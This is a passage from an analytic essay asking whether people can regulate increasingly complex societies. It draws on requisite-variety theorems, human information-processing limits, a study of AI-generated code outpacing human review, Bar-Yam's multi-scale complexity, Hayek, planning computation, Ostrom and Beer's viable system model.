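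In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) of Google DeepMind, an AI company, consider a decision-maker that has to keep doing well when the world changes in ways it knows about. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had some treatment. She can't experiment on them, so to judge their risks correctly she has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. They prove that if an agent makes nearly the best decision under every change in a very broad class, an analyst could work out an approximate causal model of its environment from its decisions alone. The closer its decisions are to the best possible, the more accurate the model. They call this a more precise version of the good regulator theorem. The theorem covers only decisions that do not alter the environment on which their success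 depends, so it fits a weather forecaster better than a central bank, though they expect they could extend it.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, deal with agents that do change their environment. Such an agent pursues goals made up of as many as n steps, and its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one given state to another. From the agent's choices between alternative goals, an analyst can form an estimate P̂ that satisfies:

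|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an event with a probability of one half and an agent with δ = 0.2, the error is at most 0.16 if the agent can handle goals of 26 steps, and at most 0.05 if it can handle 251. If the agent optimises only for immediate results, nobody can recover anything about these probabilities from its choices. An agent therefore needs a model to plan far ahead, but not to react from moment to moment. The proof assumes that the agent observes the full state of its environment and that the laws governing that environment never change. Neither assumption is true of a government.

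"Contain" also has a weak meaning here. The information is present in the agent's choices, but no separate part of the agent has to store it. The term "world model" is generally used loosely too. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that it covers everything from video generators to learned simulators, and that even a rule for choosing actions can count as implicitly containing a world model.

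*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) accepts this looseness and proves a theorem that covers every good regulator among systems that move in discrete steps without randomness. It defines a regulator as good if there is some set of starting conditions from which the regulator and its environment stay within acceptable limits forever. The regulator need not observe everything. An observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its environment, which change consistently with what it senses. These beliefs may be trivial, since the theorem covers a doorstop, with a single belief that never changes, as well as a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject Conant and Ashby's practical conclusion that designing a regulator has to begin with building a model.

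### What a public regulator has to know

These theorems require a public regulator to capture only the distinctions that matter to its goals. An agency whose only goal is to keep average inflation near 2 per cent can judge its success from a price index. If it must also keep living costs within limits for the poorest tenth of households, it needs a more detailed picture of the same economy, because the same average can hide very different increases in rent and food. Each added goal may bring new distinctions, so how complex the regulator has to be depends partly on its goals. An agency with a narrow remit can discard most of its information, while one that has to be ready for anything faces the same problem as the health institute with its varied emergencies.

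The agency also has to collect the data. If two situations look identical in its records, it has to treat them alike, however well it reasons. More data of the same kind may not help. An agency that knows only that schools closed in the places with the most infections can't tell whether the closures failed or the infections prompted them. As Richens and Everitt point out, establishing cause and effect generally requires either data from interventions or extra assumptions. The agency could close schools at different times in comparable districts, for example, or rely on what doctors already know about how the disease spreads. Gathering detailed data on people also creates political problems, whether people or machines analyse it.

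Conant and Ashby noted that if a system's statistics drift, its regulator needs a model that changes with them. Needing a model also doesn't guarantee that anyone can build one, which is as much a problem for machines as for government ministries. In *Requisite Complexity*, a modern commentary on Conant and Ashby's paper, Crutchfield connects the paper with later work on chaos and information, and stresses that complex systems are inherently difficult to predict, explain and design.

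A good record is least reassuring about rare events. For the agent that can handle 26 steps and an event with a probability of one in a thousand, the formula from Richens and colleagues gives a permitted error of 0.01, ten times the probability itself. A regulator could therefore do well in ordinary years with a model that is badly wrong about crises.

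## Is technology producing more disturbances than people can handle?

Even a regulator with a perfect model fails if disturbances arrive faster than it can respond. The case for machine regulators assumes that people are in this position because technology keeps adding to the variety of disturbances while the human capacity to respond stays much the same. Researchers have measured human capacity fairly well, but they have only indirect measures of disturbances, such as the size of societies and the length of their laws.

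### Measures of social and legal complexity

*Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity that structures global variation in human social organization* (Turchin, Currie et al., 2018) provides the broadest figures, which are historical. It uses Seshat, a databank on past societies, to score 414 societies from 30 regions over the last 10,000 years on 51 variables, grouped into nine characteristics such as population, territory, levels of hierarchy, writing and money. The nine rose and fell together so closely that a single weighted combination captured about three quarters of the variation. A society with a large population usually also had officials, written records and some form of money.

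Miranda and Freeman (2020), in *The two types of society*, found a different pattern in similar data. They sorted 271 past societies by similarity and found two broad types containing five subtypes. The studies in this field are also not very independent of one another. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review, counts eight quantitative works on the evolution of social complexity, six of which draw on the Seshat database. Still, the direction of change is fairly clear. *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* reports that complexity has risen more often than it has fallen.

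None of this measures disturbances. Many of the nine characteristics describe a society's means of responding to disturbances, such as officials and written records. A higher score could mean that a society faced more kinds of disturbance, had become better at dealing with them, or both. Figures on past societies also offer little evidence about the disturbances that computers or air travel have added.

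*Complex Societies and the Growth of the Law* (Katz, Coupette and colleagues, 2020) compared yearly editions of all federal statutes in the United States and Germany from 1994 to 2018. It counted the words, the structural elements (such as chapters, sections and paragraphs) and the cross-references between provisions.

| | US, 1994 | US, 2018 | Growth | Germany, 1994 | Germany, 2018 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
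| Words | 14.0 million | 21.2 million | 51% | 4.5 million | 7.4 million | 64% |
| Structural elements | 452,400 | 828,100 | 83% | 120,600 | 161,400 | 34% |
| Cross-references | 58,000 | 88,600 | 53% | 76,900 | 139,100 | 81% |

These are large increases for two legal systems that were already mature in 1994. But American statutes hardly became more entangled for their length: they had 4.1 cross-references per thousand words in 1994 and 4.2 in 2018. German statutes went from about 17 to 19. The growth is also slower than the totals suggest. American statutes gained 7.2 million words in 24 years, or about 820 a day, which someone reading 240 words a minute could get through in less than four minutes. (That is the net gain. Deletions hide some of the new text, and Katz and colleagues think the true amount of legislative activity is probably much higher.)

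To find out what drove the growth, the researchers grouped provisions that refer to one another into topics. Laws on social welfare and financial regulation grew fastest in both countries, and those on taxes, environmental protection and immigration also grew strongly. The researchers attribute the overall growth to the expansion of the welfare state and of the tax system that pays for it. In Germany, laws on renewable energy and the power grid also grew fast, which looks more like a response to technology.

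The welfare finding makes statutes a poor proxy for disturbances. A parliament that decides to support single parents adds an essential variable, though no new disturbance may have appeared. The length of a law also has little to do with how many disturbances it deals with. One sentence banning lead in petrol removes a whole class of poisonings, while a tax concession for a single industry may run to pages. Katz and colleagues hypothesized that a more diverse and interconnected society might create more diverse and interconnected rules, but they measured only the rules. They left the causal links between legal and social change to later research. They also left out the regulations that agencies write under the statutes. *Measuring Law Over Time* (2021), a follow-up, includes them.

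### Can anyone count a society's disturbances?

A critic could say that better data would not help, because variety depends on which differences an observer counts, so a society has no definite variety to measure. Simply adding up different organisations' counts would not work either, because several of them may count the same event. A burst water main, for example, is a repair job for the water company, a traffic problem for the police and possibly a source of infection for hospitals.

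There are also disturbances that nobody anticipates. Someone listing possible emergencies in 1990 would not have included the faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike that crashed millions of computers in July 2024 and grounded flights in many countries.

These problems rule out a single figure for a whole society, but not a count of disturbances for one specified task. A grid operator can list the faults that occur, group those that need the same response, and record how often each group occurs and how quickly it needs a response. It can also track how often the grid's frequency goes outside its limits. If this happens more often while its staff work as hard as before, they are controlling disturbances less well. The cause could be more disturbances, fewer responses or weaker ones, and the failures alone do not show which.

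### Disturbances that technology has removed

Any such count would have to subtract the disturbances that technology removes. Smallpox killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century. To control it, health services had to vaccinate each new generation, watch for outbreaks, trace contacts and isolate patients. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and after the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980, countries could stop nearly all of this work. The remaining work is to keep some vaccine in reserve and guard the last laboratory stocks.

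Famine is a more mixed case. Where people depend on the local harvest, drought, flood and blight can each leave them hungry. Railways, storage and trade reduce the variety that matters by turning most of these failures into price rises, all of which a merchant can respond to by buying grain elsewhere. But a region that imports its food depends on ports, fuel and harvests abroad, so a blocked shipping route can hurt it more than a local drought. Technology can reduce the number of disturbances while making the remaining ones affect more people.

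The law of requisite variety doesn't imply that technology adds more disturbances than it removes, and measures of social and legal complexity don't settle whether it does. The second premise may well be true of software or financial trading and false of infectious disease.

### How much can one person handle?

On the supply side there is an actual number. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits of information a second. Their main example is a skilled typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives:

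2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

The typist relies on that predictability, and types much more slowly when the text is a random string. Meister explained the figure to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, in terms close to Ashby's. He said the typist could produce any of about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, and 1,000 possibilities are about 10 bits.

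People seem to take in information slowly even when the task doesn't depend on how fast they move their fingers. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. A cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> arrangements, so one record holder, who memorised the arrangement in about 5.5 seconds, took in 11.8 bits a second. A memory champion who learned the order of a pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18. The other tasks in Zheng and Meister's survey range from about 5 bits a second, for choosing between responses in the laboratory and for memorising binary digits, to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. The figure of 10 bits a second is therefore an order-of-magnitude estimate. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) gives a lower estimate, 3 to 4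 bits a second, for the narrower ability to select and prioritise information. It bases this on the errors people made when the experiment varied how uncertain the stimuli were and how long people saw them.

Zheng and Meister's estimate counts only differences that matter to the task, so it ignores how hard the typist strikes a key. It also leaves out the unconscious control of movement. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) recounts an objection from the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski that this control engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of a person's information. Sauerbrei nevertheless told The New York Times (2024) that he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks, and public regulation consists mostly of conscious tasks.

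For regulation, a more serious omission is the difficulty of the decision. A judge who spends a week deciding between guilty and not guilty produces one bit, a far lower rate than a typist's, though her task is harder. The rate also doesn't reflect how large an effect a small message can have. An official can order a flood barrier to close by sending one bit, and motors then move the barrier.

Zheng and Meister suggest that people can get by processing 10 bits of information a second because their ancestors settled where the world was slow enough, and that even this rate is needed only in the worst situations. Engineers have likewise designed roads and junctions for human drivers. Zheng and Meister expect that once people stop driving, engineers will rebuild roads for machines that process thousands of bits a second, and that people will have to keep off them. On this view, a shortage of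 human capacity is partly the result of decisions about how fast to let systems run.

### A hundred people at ten bits a second

Suppose, for illustration, that regulating a system requires people to take in and act on 1,000 relevant bits a second. If each person handled 10 bits a second, this would take 100 people, even if they coordinated perfectly and never duplicated work. Covering all 168 hours of the week in 40-hour shifts would take 420 people, or 840 if each spent half their capacity talking to colleagues. The original 100 would fall to 25 at 40 bits a second, which is near the top of Zheng and Meister's range, and rise to roughly 300 at Wu and colleagues' estimate.

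Even 840 people would make only a modest public agency. If people can divide the work, a large total doesn't prove that they can't cope. They also need to handle only the relevant information. A high-definition video stream carries about 5 million bits a second, but a guard watching it for intruders needs to extract far less than one bit a second.

Extra people cannot help when the deadline is shorter than one person's reaction time, as it was for much of the trading in the 2010 flash crash. They also help little when one person has to understand the whole problem before anyone can act. In those cases, how many bits a second the group can process matters less than how long the first useful response takes.

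### Human checking under load

Software development provides a measured case of people trying to keep up with machine output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double output within a year, measured in pull requests. A pull request is a package of proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before it is merged.

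The company reached the goal in the tenth month. Among the 564 developers with enough data to analyse, the average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. AI does not account for all of that increase. After adjusting for changes that affected everyone in a given month, He and colleagues estimate that AI use was associated with about 1.46 times as many pull requests. They are cautious about the exact size of the effect because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

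The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the number of pull requests per reviewer about doubled. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent. On these figures, about nine times as many pull requests as before got no human review. The share that got automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

Human reviewers also commented on a smaller share of pull requests, down from about 39 to 21 per cent. The median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, but the number approved without comment roughly doubled. One would expect this if people can review only a limited amount carefully and meet extra demand with quick approvals. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the counts understate the extra work.

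It is less clear whether regulation got worse. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. The old reviews may have caught little, or the automated reviewers may have caught most of what people missed. The harm may also take longer to appear, and He and colleagues point out that these measures miss many defects, incidents and maintenance problems. The company isn't typical, because it had enthusiastic management and no limit on spending for AI tools. It could also have avoided the overload by merging fewer changes.

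Evidence from open-source projects points in a similar direction, with some complications. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by people with AI closed without explicit review. Developers with little ownership of the code got theirs approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers AI-related code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for those with such traces was lower by a median of 8.1 percentage points. But this gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor, so it may have more to do with who uses AI than with how people treat its output. Among "fleet operators", a category at the most automated end, the review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent.

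Comparable evidence from public agencies is much harder to find. An agency would have to record how many cases arrived, how many a person examined closely, and how many errors a later audit found, both before and after the load increased. Waiting times alone would not be enough. The software company kept its queue moving by letting machines approve changes. A benefits office that must by law have an official decide each claim could not do that, so the same pressure would more likely cause delays or hurried decisions.

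### Does each new regulator add to the problem?

Regulators added to relieve overload create work of their own. The anthropologist Joseph Tainter argued in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988) that societies solve problems by becoming more complex, adding specialists, officials and rules that all require labour and energy. Because people tend to use the easiest and most effective solutions first, later ones bring less benefit for the same effort. Eventually a society may use much of its labour and energy just to maintain its current conditions, with little in reserve for the next shock.

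Tainter's best-known case is the western Roman Empire. At first, plunder paid for its conquests, but the empire then had to defend and administer its territory with yearly taxes on agriculture. Emperors put less silver in the coins, and later taxed peasants more heavily to pay for a larger army and bureaucracy. Each step dealt with an immediate threat but left the empire less able to deal with the next.

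A made-up example shows how this could apply to regulators. Suppose each new agency settles twenty kinds of dispute but starts one dispute over powers with every existing agency. The first agency makes a net contribution of twenty, the tenth eleven, and the twenty-first zero. Every agency after that makes matters worse.

The historical argument is hard to test, because nobody has a common unit for the burdens and benefits of complexity, and historians also blame Rome's fall on invasion, disease and civil war. *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* notes that many societies shrank for the opposite reason, because they did not develop new institutions to control larger areas or adapt to changed conditions. New techniques can also restore the returns on complexity. *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* describes societies that first grew in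 size, then got better at handling information, for example through writing and money, and then grew again. Lawmakers can also repeal laws. Germany deliberately cut its federal acts from over 1,800 in 2005 to around 1,550 in 2011, although the total text was still much longer in 2018 than in 1994.

Tainter's argument applies to machine regulators too. The software company's automated reviewers reduced its staff's work, but someone has to find out what those reviewers miss. He and colleagues note that researchers have only begun to evaluate such tools. The trouble in the made-up example comes from assuming that every agency has to deal with every other. If each one dealt with only three others, the hundredth would be nearly as useful as the first.

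## Can people organised together regulate what no single person can?

How well a group can regulate depends on how its members are connected as well as how many there are. According to the complexity scientist Yaneer Bar-Yam, a group of people can handle more complexity than any of its members only if no single member has to coordinate the group. If he is right, a society too complex for its rulers to regulate may need better organisation more than it needs machines.

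### The ceiling on hierarchies

Bar-Yam (2002), in *Complexity rising*, considers an idealised hierarchy, in which people coordinate only through their superiors. His argument has five steps.

1. When one part of the organisation affects another, someone above both has to take account of it.
2. For the largest parts, that person is the controller at the top.
3. The controller's own behaviour must therefore reflect all the effects that these parts have on one another.
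4. So the coordinated behaviour of the whole can be no more complex than the controller, who is one human being.
5. If the organisation needs more complex coordinated behaviour than that, control has to pass to a network, in which people deal with one another directly.

On this account, a hierarchy increases the scale of one person's behaviour but not its complexity. A Roman general could move thousands of soldiers because they all did much the same thing. Managing a production line is more complex because the workers do different things that have to fit together. This limit on complexity doesn't apply where no coordination is needed, as with thermostats that each control one water bath.

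The ceiling could arise when all information has to pass through one person. Suppose an organisation has 1,000 departments, and each needs one bit of information a day about each of the others, which makes 999,000 bits in total. A director who handles 10 bits a second, the rate that Zheng and Meister estimated for human behaviour, can pass on only 288,000 in an eight-hour day, so most of the information never arrives. If the departments contact one another directly, with staff working at the same rate, each department needs about 100 seconds to receive its 999 bits and another 100 to send them.

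### Filtering, elaboration and committees

Real directors don't read every message. Bar-Yam allows for this, noting that managers reduce the information passed up a hierarchy and add detail to the commands passed down. He argues that as work became more varied, organisations added layers of management so that each manager directed fewer people.

Layers help only if the boundaries between divisions are in the right places. If the director groups the 1,000 departments into ten divisions of 100, the division heads can deal with the 99,000 bits that stay inside their divisions, but the 900,000 that cross between divisions must still go through her. If only one in a hundred of those matters, she can handle the remaining 9,000 bits in fifteen minutes. Filtering therefore works well for systems whose parts affect one another only weakly, which the social scientist Herbert Simon called nearly decomposable.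 It fails when managers leave out details that matter to another division.

Elaboration has a similar weakness. If headquarters tells a hundred branches to prepare for winter, each can work out a detailed plan, and together the plans contain far more than any director could have thought of. But these separate plans don't automatically fit together. If two branches count on the same snowplough, they have to talk to each other or ask someone above them to decide.

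A hierarchy can also set up direct links and then take no part in running them. On British railways, signalmen used a bell code to ask the next signal box whether the line was clear before passing a train on, without involving headquarters. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2019) argue in *An Introduction to Complex Systems Science and its Applications* that people can explicitly design only systems less complex than themselves, though a system that evolves can become more complex than its designers. The bell code fits this claim because people had to design only the simple code, not the complex pattern of traffic it helped to control.

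Committees complicate the argument more. The 2002 paper compares the organisation with one person, but Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam refer to the decisions that "any individual or committee" can make. A committee of specialists knows more than its chair, but only one member can usefully speak at a time in a meeting, so twenty people exchange information little faster than two. If the members avoid this by dividing up the work and dealing with one another in pairs, the committee has become a network. The claim therefore needs some limit on what counts as a committee, because if any group of people does, the claim is only that an organisation will fail at tasks that no organisation can do.

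Bar-Yam's argument is convincing for a pure hierarchy whose parts have many strong effects on one another. Few organisations are like that, as he acknowledges, so the ceiling is more useful for identifying where overload will appear than for predicting that hierarchies will collapse. The argument also assumes a human controller. Whether AI could raise the ceiling for a central ruler is a separate, partly political question.

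### How good is the historical evidence?

Bar-Yam thought that the demands on organisations had recently become more complex than a single person. He cited as evidence the fall of dictatorships in Central and South America, the end of Soviet planning, and the restructuring of western companies. He wrote that these companies often removed middle managers with little effect on production, and gave decisions to teams instead.

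The Soviet case has the clearest connection to Bar-Yam's argument. Supplying food to a large city requires matching many kinds of product, with different storage and transport needs, to hundreds or thousands of supermarkets and even more restaurants. Bar-Yam argues that a central authority could manage this only by offering a few products in a few shops, which is what communist countries were known for. He thinks planning can work when output is simple enough to describe by a product and a rate of production.

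But Soviet shops had empty shelves for other reasons too. The state kept many prices too low for supply to meet demand, and factory managers who earned bonuses for quantity had little reason to care about quality. Either problem could cause shortages even in an economy simple enough for one person to understand. The Soviet economy also wasn't a pure hierarchy. Factories employed fixers, known as *tolkachi*, who bargained directly with other enterprises for scarce materials. This bargaining fits Bar-Yam's view that lateral links become necessary when control from above fails, but it also makes the Soviet economy a poor test of what happens without those links.

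The other cases are weaker. Companies may have cut middle managers because computers made reporting cheaper, or because shareholders wanted lower costs. Most large companies still have a chief executive with layers of managers below. Nicaragua and Venezuela both returned to authoritarian rule after Bar-Yam wrote, although the world had not become simpler. He also gives no independent measure of how complex the demands on any of these organisations were. Without one, it is too easy to judge whether an organisation was complex enough by whether it survived.

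### Complexity at different scales

Bar-Yam's argument depends on the difference between complexity in the parts of a system and complexity in what the parts do together. A complexity profile measures both by giving the amount of information needed to describe the system at each scale. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (Allen, Stacey and Bar-Yam, 2014) defines the scale of a behaviour as the number of components engaged in it. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam compare a person with a gas made of the same molecules. Describing every molecule would take longer for the gas, because its molecules are arranged randomly. At the scale people can see, temperature and pressure are enough to describe the gas, while the person is still complicated.

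*A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity* (Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam, 2022) defines a system's complexity at each scale exactly. The complexity at scale 1, C(1), is the entropy of the whole system. C(2) is the mutual information between the two parts made by cutting the system once. Each further scale requires cutting one existing part in two, and C(n) is the mutual information between the two resulting pieces.

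In the published version, Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2025) illustrate the idea with two thermostats in two rooms, each either on or off. If each is on half the time, each has one bit of entropy, and the profiles are as follows.

| | Scale 1 | Scale 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostats switch independently | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Thermostats always switch together | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits |

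The rooms have a profile too, based on when each one needs heat. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam say that a system X matches its environment Y if each component of X has a distinct state for every condition to which it must respond differently. They prove that if X matches Y, then at every scale n:

C<sub>X</sub>(n) ≥ C<sub>Y</sub>(n)

This is the multi-scale law of requisite variety. If the rooms need heat independently, thermostats that always switch together fail at scale 1, because they have one bit of variety there and need two. If the rooms need heat only at the same times, thermostats that switch independently fail at scale 2, where they have no bits and need one. Ashby's original law accounts for only the first failure, because in the second case the thermostats have more variety than the rooms require, but at the wrong scale.

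The thermostats can act together without being connected. If each responds to its own room, they will be exactly as correlated as the rooms are, so two heating systems can come on together on a cold morning even though nobody has coordinated them. The formula describes which patterns of response are necessary, but not how a system produces them.

Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam apply the same reasoning to government. If every town has its own educational needs, a policy set entirely by the national government cannot suit them all, because it has too little complexity at the scale of a town. Towns would be equally ineffective if each set its own international trade policy or tried to regulate alone a company that operates in many towns. Decisions about schools have different scales, so a country could set common examinations nationally and leave teaching methods to towns.

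The divisions also have to be in the right places. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam's example is two pairs of friends who want to move two couches. Each couch weighs 200 pounds, each person can lift 100, and people can coordinate only with their own friend. They can move both couches if each pair takes one, but not if the pairs split up. Similarly, a government may have enough officials to deal with a polluted river and still fail because the officials responsible for opposite banks never meet.

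### What coordination costs

In both rows of the thermostat table the complexities add up to two bits. This is an instance of the sum rule, which states that the complexities at all scales add up to the entropies of the components taken separately:

Σ C(n) = Σ H(x)

If the behaviour of each component, taken alone, stays the same, more complexity at one scale therefore means less at another. The 2022 version of the paper shows this with a hierarchy of seven people: a leader, two subordinates, and two people under each subordinate. Suppose that each person's behaviour involves three decisions of one bit each. Everyone could copy the leader on all three. Alternatively, the leader could settle the first decision for everyone, each subordinate could settle the second for a team of three, and everyone could settle the third alone. (The leader, who belongs to neither team, settles the second decision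 only for herself.)

| Scale | Everyone copies the leader | Decisions at three levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 bits | 11 bits |
| 2 and 3 | 3 bits each | 3 bits each |
| 4 to 7 | 3 bits each | 1 bit each |
| Total | 21 bits | 21 bits |

The first arrangement suits a rescue in which all seven people must pull on the same rope, and the second suits seven social workers with different clients. No arrangement of the same decisions gives both the large-scale complexity of the first and the small-scale complexity of the second. An organisation can avoid this trade-off by adding people or machines, or by giving each person more possible actions. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam note that communication may itself add relevant behaviours.

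The profile also allows a more exact statement of the ceiling. Suppose that two halves of an organisation, A and B, have nothing in common except a set of messages, M, from the director. A standard result in information theory then gives:

I(A;B) ≤ H(M)

The left-hand side is the complexity at scale 2 when the cut falls between the two halves, so coordination between the halves can't exceed the information in the director's messages. But M has to include everything the halves share, so other shared information can raise this limit. If the halves share a rule book that hundreds of people wrote over fifty years, it can coordinate more of their behaviour than one director could, though it is less useful when something happens that its writers did not foresee.

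Like Ashby's original, the multi-scale law can show that a system will fail but not that it will succeed. The complexity profile also depends on how the analyst divides the system. The law holds for every sequence of divisions, provided the analyst divides the system and its environment in the same way, so a shortfall in the system's complexity under any one sequence is enough to show a mismatch. An earlier profile lacked this guarantee, because adding components to a system could lower its measured complexity at large scales.

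The greater difficulty is a lack of data. The 2019 paper applies the law to armies, health care and the euro without calculating any of their profiles precisely. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam acknowledge this, but think rough estimates are enough when a mismatch is large. For example, a single interest rate for the whole eurozone can't be high for a country in a boom and low for one in a slump, which is clear without measuring complexity in bits. In less obvious cases, the law can help organise an argument about who should decide what, but the evidence has to come from elsewhere.

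### Prices and local knowledge

Much of that evidence concerns markets, which coordinate more people than any organisation does. Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that an economy depends on knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", and that no central authority has most of this knowledge. A shipper knows which cargo vessels are about to sail half empty, and a manager knows about an idle machine or a worker whose skill would be more useful elsewhere. Such facts are often out of date by the time anyone could report them.

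Hayek thought statistics don't solve the problem, because a statistician has to treat things that differ in location or quality as the same. Two hundred tonnes of steel in the national figures might be no use to a factory that needs one particular grade by Thursday. He concluded that decisions that depend on local facts must be left to the "man on the spot".

The man on the spot then needs to know how his decisions fit in with everyone else's. Hayek's answer was the price system, which he illustrated with tin. If a mine closes or someone finds a new use for the metal, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. One manufacturer switches to another metal, a second redesigns a product to use less, and a third keeps buying tin because it has no substitute. The prices of the substitutes then rise too. Perhaps only a handful of people know why tin became scarcer, but tens of thousands use less of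 it. Hayek compared people who respond to prices in this way to engineers who watch a few dials.

In the complexity profile, the price is simple and large in scale, because it is one number that affects everyone who uses tin. The responses are small in scale and varied, because each user has a different way to save. A central authority would find it difficult to arrange all these savings, since it would have to know every user's options. Bar-Yam distinguishes markets, which reduce all the interactions over a resource to one changing value, from networks, in which people can exchange more specific information. A price can lead a thousand firms to use less tin, but two firms building opposite ends of a bridge need a contract, a plan or a manager to make sure the ends meet.

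Hayek thought it enough of a marvel that the price system moved people in the right direction. He did not claim that it worked perfectly, and he noted that it works less well as prices become more rigid. His argument is about how well an economy uses the information people have, and it doesn't show that the result is fair. A rise in the price of bread gives rich and poor families alike a reason to buy less, but only the poor family will go hungry by doing so.

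### Could a computer replace the market?

In the 1930s, the Polish economist Oskar Lange proposed that a socialist planning board could find the right prices by trial and error, raising a price when demand exceeded supply and lowering it when supply exceeded demand. In 1967 he wrote that computers had made this trial and error unnecessary. His answer to Hayek, quoted in Mises Wire's *Allende's Central Planning Machine*, was "So what's the trouble?" A planner could put the equations on an electronic computer and have the solution in less than a second. But elsewhere in the same essay, Lange accepted that some economic processes might be too complex for any computer, and that planners would still need the market for those.

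In a 2012 essay, *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi estimated how long it would take to compute a plan for the Soviet economy. He treated planning as linear programming, a method for finding the best use of limited resources when costs and outputs increase in proportion. With the standard algorithms he considered, the time required grows roughly as the number of variables to the power of 3.5. The Soviet economy had about 12 million kinds of product, and Shalizi generously supposed that a computer could solve a problem of that size in one second. But a useful plan also has to specify where and when each product is needed. If this multiplies the number of variables by a thousand, the time grows by a factor of 1,000<sup>3.5</sup>, or about 30 billion, and the computer would need roughly a thousand years.

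A problem with ten times as many variables requires about 3,000 times as much work, so faster computers help less than one might expect. *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning* points out that dividing the work among many machines can often save time, but that time multiplied by the amount of hardware tends to stay the same for a given method and problem. The plan must also be ready in time to act on it.

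The calculation doesn't prove that planning is impossible. Cockshott and Cottrell (2007) defend planning in *Against Hayek*, arguing among other things that prices lose information and that centralisation sometimes helps. Their case is stronger if planners look for a workable plan instead of the best one. Most products use only a few others directly, so a computer can check whether there will be enough steel for the planned number of cars without comparing every possible economy. Planners can also set totals for a region and leave the details to people there, although this returns many decisions to Hayek's "man on the spot".

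Shalizi's difficulty applies to markets too. If no computer can find the best allocation, there is no reason to think that buyers and sellers find it either. Markets reach an allocation that is good enough and keep adjusting it. Shalizi also stressed that people have to agree on what "best" means before a planner can find the best plan. Lange's equations assume that they already agree, and a government could not work out how many hospital beds are worth one new railway line just by using a faster computer.

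Hayek's problem of local knowledge is different from the problem of calculation, and more computing power does not solve it. Sensors and electronic records now capture many facts that nobody could have reported in 1945, such as the contents of every lorry in a fleet. They are less useful for facts that people have reasons to hide. A factory manager who expects the planner to raise next year's target has an incentive to understate what the factory can produce, and a larger computer would still be working from the false figure.

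### Many centres of decision

People also regulate shared resources without a market or a central authority. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how they do it, and called a system "polycentric" if it has many decision-making centres that are formally independent but take account of one another.

Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes the inshore fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where about a hundred fishers competed for the best places and sometimes fought over them. In the 1970s they began to experiment with taking turns. They listed the fishing spots, spaced so that a net in one would not block the next, and drew lots for them every September. Each boat then moved one spot east every day until January and one spot west every day from January to May, so everyone got a turn at the best spots. Enforcement took little effort, because anyone who found someone else in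 a good spot on their assigned day would object at once.

The fishers regulate their conflicts without knowing how many fish there are or where the fish will go. But the system depends on a fairly stable group of users who know one another and the coast. Ostrom found that lasting arrangements usually had clear boundaries, rules that suited local conditions, monitoring by people answerable to the users, and penalties that started small. Larger arrangements had local groups nested inside wider ones. At other Turkish fisheries described in the same book, including the one at Bodrum, the users were more varied, had conflicting interests, and failed to agree on rules.

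Ostrom found a similar pattern in public services. In the 1970s she and her colleagues compared police departments in American cities and suburbs. Small and medium-sized departments did at least as well as large ones at patrolling streets and answering calls, while crime laboratories and radio communications benefited from a larger scale. The multi-scale law would lead one to expect this, because patrol officers need to respond differently to each neighbourhood, while a laboratory runs the same tests on samples from all of them. The comparison can't test the law, since nobody measured the complexity of either job, but it independently supports the idea that different parts of one service can work best at different scales.

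### Beer's model and Project Cybersyn

The British management consultant Stafford Beer tried to turn Ashby's law into a design for whole organisations. In his viable system model, which he set out in *Brain of the Firm* (1972), any organisation that can survive on its own needs five functions:

1. operations, the units that do the work;
2. coordination, which stops the units from disrupting one another;
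3. control, which shares out resources and checks the units' performance;
4. intelligence, which looks at the outside world and the future;
5. policy, which decides what the organisation is for.

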